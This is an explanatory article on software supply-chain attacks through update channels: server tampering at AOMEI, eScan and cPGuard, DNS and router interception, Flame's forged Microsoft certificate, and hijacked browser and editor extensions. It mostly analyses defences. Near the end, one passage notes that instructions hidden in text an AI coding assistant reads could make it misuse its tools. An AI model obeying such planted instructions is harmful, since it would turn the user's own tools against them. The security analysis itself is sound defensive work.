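### AOMEI Backupper and the ten-minute swap

AOMEI Backupper is a Windows backup program from a company registered in Hong Kong. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered configuration files on the company's servers and restored the originals after five to ten minutes. Google Cloud's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) reports that its investigators had never before encountered a supply chain attack in which the changes lasted so briefly.

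The attackers used the part of AOMEI Backupper that shows promotional pop-ups. According to *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise* (Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram, 2026), the program regularly requests two configuration files from AOMEI's servers. One identifies an archive of promotional material to download and gives its checksum, which is a hash of the archive's contents. The other controls what a companion program displays.

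During the attacks, the archive also contained malware. The companion program opened a web page from the archive in a one-by-one-pixel window, and the page started the malware. The malware installed a backdoor and then deleted itself. The backdoor contacted the attackers' server and could receive new code from it.

Backupper compared the archive's checksum with the one listed in the configuration file, but it could not verify the configuration file itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the genuine archive has the checksum 4821 and the attackers' archive has 9067. If the attackers change the listed checksum to 9067, their archive passes the check.

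| What the attackers change | Checksum in the configuration file | Checksum of the downloaded archive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4821 | 4821 | Backupper accepts the genuine archive |
| Only the archive | 4821 | 9067 | Backupper rejects the malware |
| The archive and the configuration file | 9067 | 9067 | Backupper accepts the malware |

The comparison shows only that the archive matches the configuration file, not who made either of them. It can detect a damaged download, or an archive changed by someone who could not also change the configuration file.

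Backupper used MD5, an old checksum function, but a stronger one would have made no difference, because the attackers could compute the checksum of their own archive and write it into the file. They would have needed the vendor's private key to forge a signature.

### How AOMEI responded

ManageEngine, the IT management company where Santharam and colleagues work, first noticed the malware on 28 May at two unrelated customers in different countries. It warned AOMEI in June. AOMEI at first blamed someone intercepting its updates in transit, according to *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026). The mistake was easy to make, since anyone who inspected the server outside those few minutes would have found the genuine files.

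AOMEI says it then fixed some possible weaknesses but could not find the cause. The attackers struck at least twice more. AOMEI found traces of the intrusion in its server logs only after ManageEngine told it, in July, exactly when one of the changes had happened.

On 20 October, AOMEI said it had not yet identified or notified the infected customers. Repairing the server had not removed the backdoor from their computers. ManageEngine had not verified that the attackers had lost access to AOMEI's systems.

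The number of infected computers is unknown. Google found victims in almost a dozen countries, in IT services, telecommunications and higher education, and thinks the true number is probably higher. It also suspects there were other attack windows it did not see.

The server sent the malware to anyone whose program checked in at the right moment, so the attackers could not choose their victims as precisely as in the Notepad++ case. But the malware stopped if the computer appeared to be in China, if the computer's location could not be determined, or if certain security products were present. ManageEngine cautioned that avoiding China doesn't show where the attackers were based, because they may have done it to mislead investigators.

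### eScan and the blocked repair

eScan is an antivirus program from the Indian company MicroWorld Technologies. On 20 January 2026, some of its update servers distributed a malicious file for about two hours. SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack* quotes the company's explanation that someone had gained access to the configuration of a regional update server and placed the file among the updates. The company took the affected servers offline for more than eight hours.

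By then, the malicious update had already blocked further updates on infected computers. It changed the Windows hosts file, which can override the normal lookup of a website's address, so that eScan's update requests failed. The security blog HackingPassion adds that the malware deleted eScan's remote support tool and set the antivirus program to ignore the main Windows and program folders.

A malicious update can use an antivirus program's extensive rights over a computer against the program itself, so the company could not send the repair as another update. Customers had to contact its support staff for a clean-up tool and run it themselves. Customers who didn't know about the attack might not have noticed a problem, because the updates failed silently.

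eScan and Morphisec, the security firm that made the attack public, disagree about how serious it was. Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that the malicious update installed a second program that may have downloaded more malware, and that Morphisec advised users to assume the attackers had compromised their computers. eScan says it found no evidence of further downloads, stolen data or remote access. However, its notice to customers described much the same changes to their computers as Morphisec did, so the two agree that updates were blocked.

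Accounts also differ on who found the attack. eScan says it detected the problem before anyone outside the company reported it. But Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026) says the developers contained the attack on 21 January, after Morphisec informed them.

eScan says the attack affected a "small subset" of its customers and declines to give a number. HackingPassion's *Supply Chain Attack* puts it at hundreds of machines, but a personal blog is weak evidence for a figure that the company has not confirmed.

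### cPGuard and about 2,950 web servers

cPGuard protects Linux servers that host websites. On 2 November 2026, about 2,950 of these servers installed a malicious update and ran it as root, the account with full control of a Linux machine. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, reports that the attacker had stolen a key to the storage from which the vendor, OPSSHIELD, distributed its updates. The company does not yet know how.

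The attacker worked quickly, according to Duggan's timeline in *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers* (2026). All times are in UTC.

- **1 November, 15:38:** The attacker began probing the company's billing portal, and an hour later ordered a free trial of cPGuard under a false name.
- **21:17:** They installed the trial on their own server to study how it communicated with the company. cPGuard flagged and banned them twice within the next 35 minutes.
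- **22:58:** They could run commands on the company's billing and licensing server.
- **2 November, 02:04 to 02:09:** They uploaded the fake updates.
- **02:08 to 03:20:** Customers' servers installed them.

The fake update came about ten hours after the first probe that OPSSHIELD noticed. The company thinks this speed reflects attackers' use of AI tools to find weaknesses and write programs. That is possible, but the speed alone does not prove it, because the attacker may have prepared before that probe.

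The end of the installation period is also uncertain. OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) says the company detected the attack within 12 hours. Its sample log entries show servers installing malicious versions between 02:46 and 12:46. The company labels these entries as examples and warns that timestamps may differ, so they don't disprove the shorter period. But if the entries come from a real server and their times are in UTC, customers' servers were still installing malicious versions more than ten hours after the upload.

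The malicious update collected password hashes, database passwords, records of typed commands and other sensitive files. It sent them to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, where the attacker could collect them later. (The M.E.Doc and X_TRADER malware had also communicated through their vendors' own sites.)

The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that the attacker had taken 32 files, each from a different customer's server. That is about one in 90 of the servers that ran the update, although the company warned that the count might change. This does not show whether the attacker chose those 32 servers or ran out of time.

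The update also left a hidden program that gives root access, which Duggan described as a "setuid" shell. Such a shell normally helps only someone who can already run programs on the server. The company described the malicious update as a short data collector, not a lasting implant. The attacker therefore may not have been able to return to all 2,950 servers, though stolen passwords and keys could have given access to some.

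Unlike the eScan attacker, the cPGuard attacker did not block later updates, so OPSSHIELD could send a repair through the same channel. The repair removed the hidden program, but customers had to change the stolen passwords and keys themselves, including on any other systems where they had used them.

### Which checks would have stopped these attacks?

HTTPS would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the attackers controlled the vendor's server or the hosting behind it. Signatures would have helped more, but how much depends on what the updater verifies and where the vendor keeps the signing key.

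| Product | If the updater had verified the program's signature | If it had also verified a signed manifest or configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Notepad++ | It would have rejected a program that the maintainer had not signed | It would also have rejected the false manifest |
| AOMEI Backupper | It would have rejected the unsigned malware, but not every malicious pop-up | It would have rejected the altered files before downloading anything |
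| eScan | It would have accepted the malware if the attackers had eScan's certificate | It would have helped only if the manifest had a different key that the attackers lacked |
| cPGuard | It would have rejected the update if the signing key was out of the attacker's reach | It would have added little against a newly written fake update |

The updater must also check who signed the update. VeraPort, the South Korean installer that Lazarus abused, accepted a valid signature from any company. Notepad++ would have had the same weakness if its updater had accepted an installer signed with someone else's certificate.

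AOMEI's case shows why verifying programs is not enough. On 20 July, the attackers used an invisible pop-up to make computers send them Windows password hashes, a method that Martin and Greig say could work even where security software blocked the malware. To prevent this, Backupper would have had to verify the configuration files and everything they caused it to display. A vendor could fully secure its normal updates and still be open to this attack if its program fetched advertisements without the same checks.

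Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports Morphisec's claim that the eScan attackers signed the malicious files with a compromised eScan certificate. If the signature was valid, an ordinary signature check would have approved the malware; otherwise, the updater either did not check signatures or did not check them properly. An updater that required a second signature, from a key stored elsewhere, could have stopped the attack in both cases.

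It is not clear whether cPGuard's updater checked signatures at all. The stolen storage key let the attacker upload files but not sign them. However, the attacker also controlled the billing and licensing server and copied three of the company's cloud servers, so signing would have given little protection if the signing key was on any of those machines.

Vendors could also check their update servers from outside and compare what they receive with what they published, but this would have worked poorly against the two quieter attacks. An hourly check would usually miss a ten-minute change like AOMEI's. The Notepad++ attackers sent the false manifest only to chosen users, so a monitor elsewhere would probably have received the genuine one every time.

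## Can an update be hijacked without breaking into the vendor?

Yes, an attacker who controls part of the network between a computer and the vendor can answer an update request in the vendor's place, and an updater with weak checks will install whatever the attacker sends. This attack doesn't touch the vendor's systems, so the vendor's logs may contain no sign of it. AOMEI first suspected this kind of attack when its updates turned malicious, but the intruders were on its server. An attacker can also hijack updates without controlling any of the network, by registering an update address that a program still uses but nobody owns.

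### How an attacker answers in the vendor's place

Before an updater can contact the vendor's server, the computer has to ask a name server for that server's address. This DNS lookup usually travels through the local router and the internet provider. An attacker who controls the router, the provider or the name server can reply with a different server's address. The updater then receives a false manifest from that server and, if it checks nothing further, downloads and runs the attacker's program.

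HTTPS and signature checks interrupt this attack at different steps. With HTTPS, the server must present a certificate for the vendor's name. The attacker's server normally can't, so the updater ends the connection before it receives a manifest. Without HTTPS, a signature check still blocks the attacker's own program, but it may not block a rollback to an old, genuine version.

The table assumes that HTTPS covers both the manifest and the program, and that the updater accepts only the vendor's own signature.

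| The updater's protection | Attacker on the network | Attacker who owns the update address |
|---|---|---|
| None | Can run any program | Can run any program |
| HTTPS only | Can only block updates | Can run any program |
| Signature check on the program only | Can offer an old version or block updates | Can offer an old version or block updates |
| Both | Can only block updates | Can offer an old version or block updates |

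HTTPS doesn't help in the last column because anyone who owns an address can get a genuine certificate for it.

### From Evilgrade to Flame

*Evilgrade* (Amato, 2008), a conference talk, presented a toolkit for injecting fake updates into many programs. The first release targeted Java, iTunes, Winamp and OpenOffice, among other programs (Rapid7, *Evilgrade will destroy us all*, 2008). In the demonstration video, the toolkit used a false name lookup and the Java updater to run code on a fully patched Windows machine. Krebs on Security (2010) reported that by November 2010 the toolkit worked against more than 60 programs that did not check signatures properly.

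Rapid7's list also includes "Notepad", which probably means Notepad++, since Windows' own Notepad had no separate updater. If so, a weakness in Notepad++'s updates was publicly known 17 years before the 2025 attack.

Windows Update did check signatures, so imitating it required a way to sign programs as Microsoft. The makers of Flame, malware that spied on targets in the Middle East, found one. Security firms exposed Flame in May 2012, after it had infected fully patched Windows 7 machines over local networks.

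Kaspersky's *‘Gadget’ in the middle* (2012) explains how Flame spread. An infected computer announced itself to others on its network as a proxy, a machine that passes on other machines' web traffic. Computers set to detect proxies automatically then sent their traffic through it. When one of them contacted Windows Update, the infected machine sent it a fake update called "Desktop Gadget Platform", which downloaded Flame. The attackers could limit this to chosen internet addresses.

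Flame spread this way only within a network where it had already infected one machine. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012) stressed that attackers needed a position on the network and an unauthorised certificate to imitate Windows Update.

### How Flame's makers forged a Microsoft certificate

The forgery began with a Microsoft service that issued certificates to businesses for licensing Terminal Server, its software for working on a Windows computer remotely. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) reports that these certificates led back to an authority that Windows trusted. Versions of Windows before Vista accepted programs signed with them. Vista and later versions rejected such programs because the certificates contained an unrecognised field marked "critical". The attackers needed a certificate without that field, which the service did not issue.

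They got around this through a weakness in MD5, the hash function the service used. A signature covers only a certificate's hash, so if two certificates have the same hash (a collision), a signature made for one is also valid for the other. The attackers prepared a licensing certificate that the service would sign and a second certificate with the same MD5 hash but without the critical field. Once the service had signed the first, they copied the signature to the second.

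As a simplified example, suppose that a certificate is a single number and that its hash is the remainder after dividing by 97. The licensing certificate is 412 and the one the attackers want is 655, so their hashes are 24 and 73. But both certificates have room for meaningless data, which here means that the attackers may add a small number to each. They add 60 to the first and 11 to the second, which gives 472 and 666. Both now have the hash 84, so Microsoft's signature for 472 also fits 666. (MD5 has vastly more possible hashes than 97, so real attackers also have to exploit mathematical flaws in the function.)

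The attackers also had to predict what the service would write into the certificate, including its serial number and dates. In the example, if the service added 5 more than they expected, the licensing certificate would become 477, with the hash 89, and the signature would no longer be valid for the other certificate. Microsoft's service used predictable serial numbers and dates, but the request had to arrive at exactly the right moment.

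Alexander Sotirov, who had worked on a similar attack in 2008, told Ars Technica that the attackers had to hit a one-millisecond window and probably needed many attempts. He thought the computing power had cost at most about $200,000.

Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, discovered that Flame's makers had used a previously unknown kind of MD5 collision attack. He said that designing it took world-class cryptanalysis (CWI, 2012). Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, later reconstructed more of the method.

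Less skilled attackers could probably have forged such a certificate too. Stevens and his colleagues had published the code for their own collision attack in June 2009, because they believed certificate authorities had stopped using MD5 that January. Microsoft had required the authorities to stop but had overlooked its own licensing service, which the attackers apparently exploited in February 2010.

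### What Microsoft changed

On 3 June 2012, Microsoft withdrew trust from all the authorities behind the licensing certificates, including those that Flame had not used. It moved licensing to a new authority that Windows does not trust and stopped issuing licensing certificates that could sign programs.

Windows Update had until then accepted various Microsoft certificates, according to Computerwoche's *Microsoft will update Windows Update to stymie Flame-like attacks*, much as the ASUS updater accepted any certificate from ASUS. Kandek's *Microsoft vs. Flame* (2012) reports that the new version trusted only a single, newly created certificate. Microsoft also strengthened the connection between the updater and its servers. It then added a feature that downloads a list of untrusted certificates once a day to computers running Windows Vista or later with automatic updates turned on, so that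 it can quickly disable a forged or stolen certificate (Microsoft, 2012).

The new certificate used SHA-1, a stronger hash function than MD5, but researchers later found weaknesses in SHA-1 too. Since 2019, Microsoft has signed Windows updates only with SHA-2, the successor to SHA-1. Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing* (2026) describes a default signing method, planned for 2027, that should also resist attacks by quantum computers.

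### Spying groups that choose weaker updaters

More recent attackers have avoided the work of forging a certificate by hijacking programs that fetch updates without HTTPS and don't check signatures properly.

In mid-2023, the security firm Volexity investigated several organisations whose Macs and Windows PCs had installed malware through automatic updates. It traced false DNS responses to one organisation's internet provider, having first suspected that attackers had taken over the organisation's firewall. The false responses stopped as soon as the provider restarted some equipment and took other parts offline, so nobody could tell which device the attackers had used.

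According to TechSpot, Volexity's chief executive, Steven Adair, said the attackers had hacked the equipment that carried the provider's traffic, not its name servers. Customers who used another company's name servers were also exposed, because their lookups still passed through that equipment.

One of the hijacked programs was 5KPlayer, a media player. Each time it started, it checked for a new version of YoutubeDL, a component for downloading videos, over an unencrypted connection. The attackers replied that there was one, and the player downloaded a trojanised copy that fetched spying malware for Mac or Windows. In one case, the attackers then installed a browser extension that stole the victim's cookies, which can give access to online accounts.

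Volexity blamed a group it calls StormBamboo, but its 2024 report did not name the provider, the victims or their countries. ThaiCERT (2025), Thailand's computer emergency team, describes Kaspersky's findings about the same group, which others call Evasive Panda and link to China. Between November 2022 and 2024, the group falsified lookups for sites including the Chinese company Tencent's update servers, and attacked victims in Turkey, China and India.

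TheWizards, another group aligned with China, can use a single infected computer on the victim's network to hijack updates. In 2025, ESET described the group's tool, Spellbinder, which makes that computer announce itself as a router. Nearby Windows machines then start sending traffic to the infected computer, which gives false answers to lookups for sites of Chinese companies such as Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi.

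In 2024, the group used Spellbinder to make Tencent's messaging program QQ install malware that fetched a backdoor. The false manifest contained the MD5 hash of the attackers' file and an empty field that appears to be for a signature, so QQ evidently did not require one. ESET has seen victims in the Philippines, Cambodia, the United Arab Emirates, mainland China and Hong Kong, including individuals and gambling companies.

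PlushDaemon, also aligned with China, hijacks updates through compromised routers. ESET's *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2025) says the group probably breaks into the routers through software flaws or weak passwords. The router then sends all DNS lookups to the attackers' name server, which returns a false address when a lookup concerns a software update.

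ESET studied closely how PlushDaemon hijacks updates to Sogou Pinyin, a program for typing Chinese that TheWizards had also exploited. It says PlushDaemon hijacks many other popular Chinese programs in the same way. Since 2019, ESET has found victims in the United States, Taiwan, mainland China, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Cambodia. They include a university in Beijing, a Taiwanese electronics maker and the Cambodian branch of a Japanese manufacturer.

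ESET writes that these tools let PlushDaemon attack targets anywhere in the world, but the group first has to take over a router that the target uses.

### A router toolkit still active in 2026

Cisco Talos' *Knife Cutting the Edge* describes DKnife, a set of seven programs for routers and similar devices. Attackers have used it since at least 2019, and its command servers were still active in January 2026. DKnife can hijack Android app updates and replace Windows programs as people download them.

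Talos found 185 prepared replies for hijacking apps on one of the attackers' servers. Most were for popular Chinese-language services, including news, video, shopping and taxi apps. The files show which apps the attackers wanted to hijack, but not whether every app would have accepted the fake update. Talos does not say how many victims there were, and warns that other servers may contain different target lists.

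Talos found that a server resembling DKnife's other servers also held WizardNet, the backdoor that TheWizards installed through QQ. Talos thinks the two toolkits share developers or operators.

Some of the malware that DKnife installs still depends on the hijacked router after installation. One Android backdoor gets the address of its command server by requesting a page from Baidu. Baidu's site returns nothing, but DKnife intercepts the request and supplies the address. If the phone moves to another network or the owner replaces the router, the backdoor may be unable to find a new command server, which would make it less reliable for the attackers than malware that contacts its server directly.

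### An update address for ten dollars

In March 2026, Huntress noticed that adware from a company called Dragon Boss Solutions was disabling antivirus programs on its customers' computers. Huntress' *When PUPs Grow Fangs*, published in April, reports that the adware carried a valid signature and silently installed updates with full system rights. One variant first checked for updates at a domain that nobody had registered. Anyone could have bought the domain for about $10 and used it to run programs on every computer with that variant.

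Huntress tested this in a laboratory. The adware itself was signed, but its updater silently installed an unsigned package. The package had to be the expected size, and an HTTPS connection needed a certificate from a recognised authority. An attacker who bought the domain could have met both conditions.

Huntress registered the domain itself, as well as another that a different variant used as a fallback. Within 24 hours, 23,565 different internet addresses in 124 countries had tried to fetch updates, 54% of them in the United States. Huntress linked 324 addresses to especially sensitive networks:

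- 221 at universities and colleges
- 41 at power companies, transport networks and other infrastructure operators
- 35 at government bodies
- 24 at schools
- 3 at healthcare organisations

The number of computers may be higher or lower than 23,565, because many computers in an office can share one internet address and a laptop can use several in a day. Huntress put the number at more than 25,000 in its headline. An attacker would also have faced fewer defenses than usual, because the adware had been removing antivirus programs from infected computers.

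### How many computers can interception reach?

An attacker on a network can reach only the computers that send their traffic through a point the attacker controls. Those computers must also run a program with a weak updater and check for updates while the attacker is there. Flame's fake updates and Spellbinder work on one local network at a time, and PlushDaemon has to take over a router for each group of victims. An attacker on the vendor's server, by contrast, can potentially reach all of a program's users.

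An attacker inside an internet provider can reach many more people. If a hypothetical provider had a million customers and 2% of them used a vulnerable program, the attacker could reach 20,000 customers. In the case that Volexity investigated, the attackers used the provider to reach chosen organisations rather than everyone they could.

Attackers can also take over many individual routers. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that Russian military hackers stole Microsoft Office login tokens from users on more than 18,000 networks by redirecting DNS lookups at routers. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* describes the devices as insecure home and small-office equipment. SecurityBrief Asia's *Global router hijack uses rogue DNS to monetise web* (2026) reports a separate campaign against older routers, with signs of activity in more than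 three dozen countries.

Neither campaign is known to have hijacked updates, but attackers with this much control over lookups could try. If each of the 18,000 networks had five computers and one computer in ten ran a weak updater, the attackers could reach about 9,000 computers. The number of computers per network and the share with a weak updater are guesses. That share could be much lower outside China, since most of the programs in the recent cases are Chinese.

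The unregistered domain had no such geographical limit, because every copy of that variant had the same address built in. Anyone could have registered it for $10 and gained access to perhaps twice as many machines as the 18,000 routers in this example, without a break-in. But such opportunities are probably rare among well-maintained programs. If a vendor lost its main update address, updates would fail and someone would probably notice. A lapsed fallback address is easier to miss, because updates keep working as long as the main address does.

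## What happens when a browser extension's update falls into other hands?

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or translating pages. People install extensions from a store that the browser's maker runs, and the store then sends them each new version. An attacker who controls the developer's store account can therefore hijack an extension without a server, a signing key or a position on the network. Attackers have gained that control by tricking developers and by buying extensions. Others have published a useful extension themselves and added malicious code in a later update.

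### One account, and permissions that carry over

Like other app stores, the Chrome Web Store signs new versions with its own key. Google's *Verified uploads in the Chrome Web Store* (2025) explains that this happens automatically on upload. If a version passes review, the store pushes it to the extension's users, and most extensions give no sign that they have changed.

Users grant permissions when they install an extension, and later versions keep them, so an update needs the user's approval only if it requires further permissions. Attackers can therefore request permissions before they need them. DomainTools' *The AI Frame Campaign Continues* describes a fake login-code generator that requested access to every website, although its code never used that access. DomainTools thinks the generator's makers wanted the permission in place for a later malicious update.

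An extension with access to all websites can do a lot of harm. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists collecting browsing history, redirecting searches, copying data from banking sites and stealing passwords. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Chrome Browser Extensions* (2024) warns that such an extension may also be able to take session cookies, which let an attacker impersonate a logged-in user without a password.

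An extension usually can't run programs on the computer, because the browser confines it. A hijacked extension therefore gives an attacker access to the browser and perhaps to the user's online accounts, which is less access than the backdoored updates of M.E.Doc or SolarWinds gave.

### Cyberhaven, Christmas 2024

Cyberhaven sells software, including a Chrome extension, that stops employees from leaking company data. On 24 December 2024, an email arrived at the extension's public support address. It seemed to come from the Chrome Web Store and warned of an urgent policy violation that could get the extension removed, according to TechNadu's *16 Chrome Extensions Put Over 600,000 Users at Risk of Data Theft*.

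An employee followed the link to a genuine Google page, where an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" requested access to the employee's account. The security blogger dmpdump notes in *Trojanized Chrome Extensions* that this access included permission to update and publish Chrome extensions. The employee approved the request.

Cyberhaven (2024) says that the account had multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, but that no such request appeared. The employee was probably already logged in and was only granting a permission, so the attacker never needed the password. The company's chief executive, Ting (2024), writes in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that the attack compromised the employee's credentials, but the company says in its more detailed technical report that it did not.

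The attacker then added malicious code to a copy of a clean version of the extension and uploaded it, and it passed Google's review. The code was active from 01:32 UTC on 25 December to 02:50 UTC on 26 December, a little over 25 hours. Cyberhaven noticed it after about 22 hours and removed the malicious version within another hour. The code remained active for almost two more hours, perhaps because browsers still had to fetch the clean replacement.

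The malicious extension received its target website from a command server. On the computers Cyberhaven examined, the target was always Facebook. If the user was logged in there, the extension collected the access token, cookies and details of any advertising accounts. It also scanned the page for QR codes, probably to get past Facebook's security checks. The attacker thus selected victims by the accounts they used, whereas the CCleaner attackers had selected them by employer. A browser that never opened Facebook received the instructions but sent no Facebook data.

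GBHackers' *Cyberhaven Hacked* reports that the extension had more than 400,000 users. Nobody has published the number of browsers that received the malicious version, but it must be lower, because Cyberhaven says that version reached only a portion of its customers, and Ting says it affected only browsers that updated during those 25 hours. Most of the extension's users were on work computers, many of which were probably switched off over Christmas.

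### The other extensions in the campaign

Cyberhaven was one of many targets. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) reported that the known total had grown from 16 extensions with 600,000 users to 36 with about 2.6 million. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, which found over 30 other "potentially compromised" extensions.

These totals probably include some extensions that nobody hijacked. SecurityWeek's *Cyberhaven Chrome Extension Hack Linked to Widening Supply Chain Campaign* reports that John Tuckner, founder of the extension security firm Secure Annex, connected 29 extensions, three of them compromised in 2023 and 16 in December 2024. Tuckner and researcher Wladimir Palant then found that some developers had added the data-collecting code themselves, as part of a kit for making money from their users, so those extensions collected users'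 data without an attacker taking over their updates.

### The sale of The Great Suspender

The Great Suspender saved memory by pausing unused browser tabs and had about two million users. In June 2020, its creator, Dean Oemcke, handed it to a new owner without naming them. McConnell recalls in *Malware in open-source web extensions* (2021) that the announcement mentioned a purchase, which was odd for a free program.

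In October, the new owner released a version that differed from the extension's public source code. It fetched a script from a site disguised as a well-known analytics service and had a new permission to intercept web requests. The site sent a harmless script to anyone who visited it directly, so investigators never established what the real one did. They suspected advertising fraud and feared the theft of passwords.

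The owner removed the malicious code a month later, but most browsers kept the bad version, apparently because that version had turned off automatic updates. The cleaned version kept the extra permissions, according to CNCF's *The Great Suspender* (2021), a report from an open-source software foundation. Microsoft had flagged the extension as malware by 23 November, but Google did not remove it or disable it in users' browsers until 4 February 2021.

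Another developer, Hugo Xu, found it exhausting to maintain the ad-blocking extensions Nano Adblocker and Nano Defender and sold them to an undisclosed group of developers. McConnell reports that Nano Defender began collecting data from its more than 200,000 users immediately after the sale.

Popular extensions can sell for five or six figures, according to Brinkmann (2024). At $100,000, an extension with two million users would cost five cents per user. The buyer doesn't need to break into anything, so better protection of the developer's account would not prevent the sale.

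### ShadyPanda's patience

Koi Security, which sells tools for scanning extensions, gave the name ShadyPanda to a group that built up its own extensions. In December 2025, Koi reported that the group had infected 4.3 million users over seven years.

The Hacker News (2025) describes five extensions with 300,000 installs that received a malicious update in mid-2024. Three had been harmless for years, and Google had at one point featured and verified one of the five, a cleaning tool called Clean Master. After the update, the extensions contacted a server every hour and ran whatever code it returned, with full access to the browser. They sent the user's browsing history to the attackers, but behaved normally if someone opened the browser's tools for inspecting code.

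The other set was five extensions for Microsoft's Edge browser with about four million installs, three million of them for a program called WeTab. Koi says they recorded every address visited, every search and every mouse click. The group released them around 2023, and published accounts don't show that they began as harmless programs. Extensions documented as turning malicious therefore account for only about 7% of the 4.3 million.

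Information Age reported that WeTab's publisher disputes the findings and says its own checks found no backdoor. Koi mainly claims that WeTab spied on users, which a program can do without a backdoor.

Koi later raised its total to 5.6 million after linking more than 100 further extensions to the group. But it classed only nine of those as actively malicious and more than 85 as "dormant sleepers", which had not yet run malicious code. Koi appears to count the sleepers' users as victims anyway. It expects the group to make the sleepers malicious eventually, which is plausible given what happened in 2024, but not certain.

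### What the store counts measure

News reports have described the same 4.3 million as installs, downloads and infected users, which are different things. An install count can include people who removed the extension long ago, and one person may install it in several browsers. The Hacker News notes that ShadyPanda may also have inflated the number to make its extensions look popular.

Google also measures active users over seven days. According to *Update your Chrome Web Store item*, Google lets developers release a version gradually only if their extension has more than 10,000 seven-day active users. This count gives a better estimate of how many browsers could soon receive an update, but it still doesn't show how many received a particular version.

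The share of an extension's store-listed users who receive a malicious version depends mostly on how long that version circulates. The Great Suspender's malicious version stayed in most browsers for up to four months, so it may have reached close to two million users. Cyberhaven's circulated for about a day, so the store's count of 400,000 users is a poor estimate of its reach.

### Extensions for code editors

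Programmers also install extensions in code editors such as Microsoft's VS Code, and these extensions can run programs on the computer. *Software Dark Matter* (2026), a study of hidden components in software packages, points out that VS Code extensions have access to local files, source code and stored passwords and keys. An attacker could use that access to get into the programmer's company. The study also examined plugins for Jenkins, a build system. These plugins can have access to signing keys and the systems that release software.

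A hijacked editor extension with far fewer users than a popular browser extension could still start a chain of compromises, as the trojanised Trivy did in March 2026.

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) cites research that found suspicious behaviour in 5.6% of 52,000 VS Code extensions, or about 2,900. These extensions are not necessarily all malicious, let alone hijacked, but *JavaSith* (2025), a paper on a tool for analysing extensions, cites reports of VS Code extensions that mined cryptocurrency or stole sensitive information. VS Code delays extension updates by two hours, which gives others some time to spot a bad version.

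*Agent Skills in the Wild* cites 24 vulnerabilities in editors with built-in AI assistants. Instructions hidden in text that an assistant reads could make it misuse its tools, so an attacker might not need to change an extension's code.

### Can store review catch a bad update?

Google reviews every new version of an extension and re-examines published extensions from time to time, so Koi is too harsh on Google when it blames the stores for checking extensions only when developers submit them. The checks still miss a lot. Google looks more closely at new developers, new extensions, dangerous permission requests and large code changes, but a small change to an established extension with broad permissions may not get this extra scrutiny.

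*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024), a study of the Chrome Web Store's checks, found that 86% of the extensions that broke the rules closely resembled ones the store had already vetted, yet Google took months or years to remove them.

Reviewers also cannot examine code that an extension will fetch later. Google's newer technical rules, Manifest V3, ban extensions from running code from a remote server. McConnell thought the ban would have made The Great Suspender's malware easier to find, but would not have blocked the attack on Nano Defender's users.

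A ban is also hard to enforce because attackers can hide what they fetch. Koi found an extension that waited three days and then downloaded code disguised as an image, on only about 10% of page loads. A reviewer would have seen no download on the first day, but loading 20 pages after the three-day wait would have given about an 88% chance of triggering it (1 − 0.9²⁰). Testing extensions again after a few days would therefore help more than testing them longer on the first day.

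Another gap is that a ban on remote code doesn't stop attacks like the one on Cyberhaven. In that attack, the malicious code was already in the extension. The server supplied only settings, such as the name of the target website, and many legitimate extensions fetch settings too.

The stores also have more to review. *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026) reports that monthly registrations of new Chrome developers more than doubled in a year as AI made extensions easier to write. *Chrome Web Store updates* (Bay, 2026) says that in August Google set a default limit of two extensions per publisher, although publishers can keep their existing extensions and request a higher limit. Google is also ending the "Featured" badge that Clean Master once carried.

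### Protecting the account and announcing a sale

After the attack, Cyberhaven complained that the Chrome Web Store did not let it sign its own extension. Four months later, in May 2025, Google introduced an option called verified uploads. A developer who chooses it signs each new version with a private key, and the store rejects any upload without that signature. This would probably have stopped the Cyberhaven attacker, who could publish new versions but had no access to the company's signing keys.

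Verified uploads are optional, and the attack on Trust Wallet's extension in December 2025 came seven months after Google introduced them. Either Trust Wallet had not turned them on or the attacker also had the signing key. Verified uploads also don't protect against a publisher like ShadyPanda, or against a sale, because the seller can hand over the key.

A browser could disable an extension after a sale until the user accepts the new owner. Brinkmann wrote in 2024 that browsers did not even tell users when an extension changed owners, and recommended an extension called Under New Management that does. According to Microsoft, the Edge store page shows the previous owner's name until the new owner publishes an update. Since August 2026, Google has required developers to tell users when they change how they handle data, but a buyer who plans to steal data is unlikely to comply.

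### Removal and company allow-lists

If Google decides an extension is malware, it disables the extension in every browser, and users cannot turn it back on. For lesser violations, Google removes the extension from the store but leaves existing copies running for several weeks. The developer can return with a corrected version. Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* describes an extension that Google removed in January 2026 for stealing users' conversations with AI chatbots. It came back in July with a clean update, but another update two weeks later made it open an advertising link every time it updated.

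In July 2026, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with more than 1.6 million installs, after a security firm found hidden code in it for collecting browsing history. The code was switched off, and there was no evidence that it had sent any data, according to ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026).

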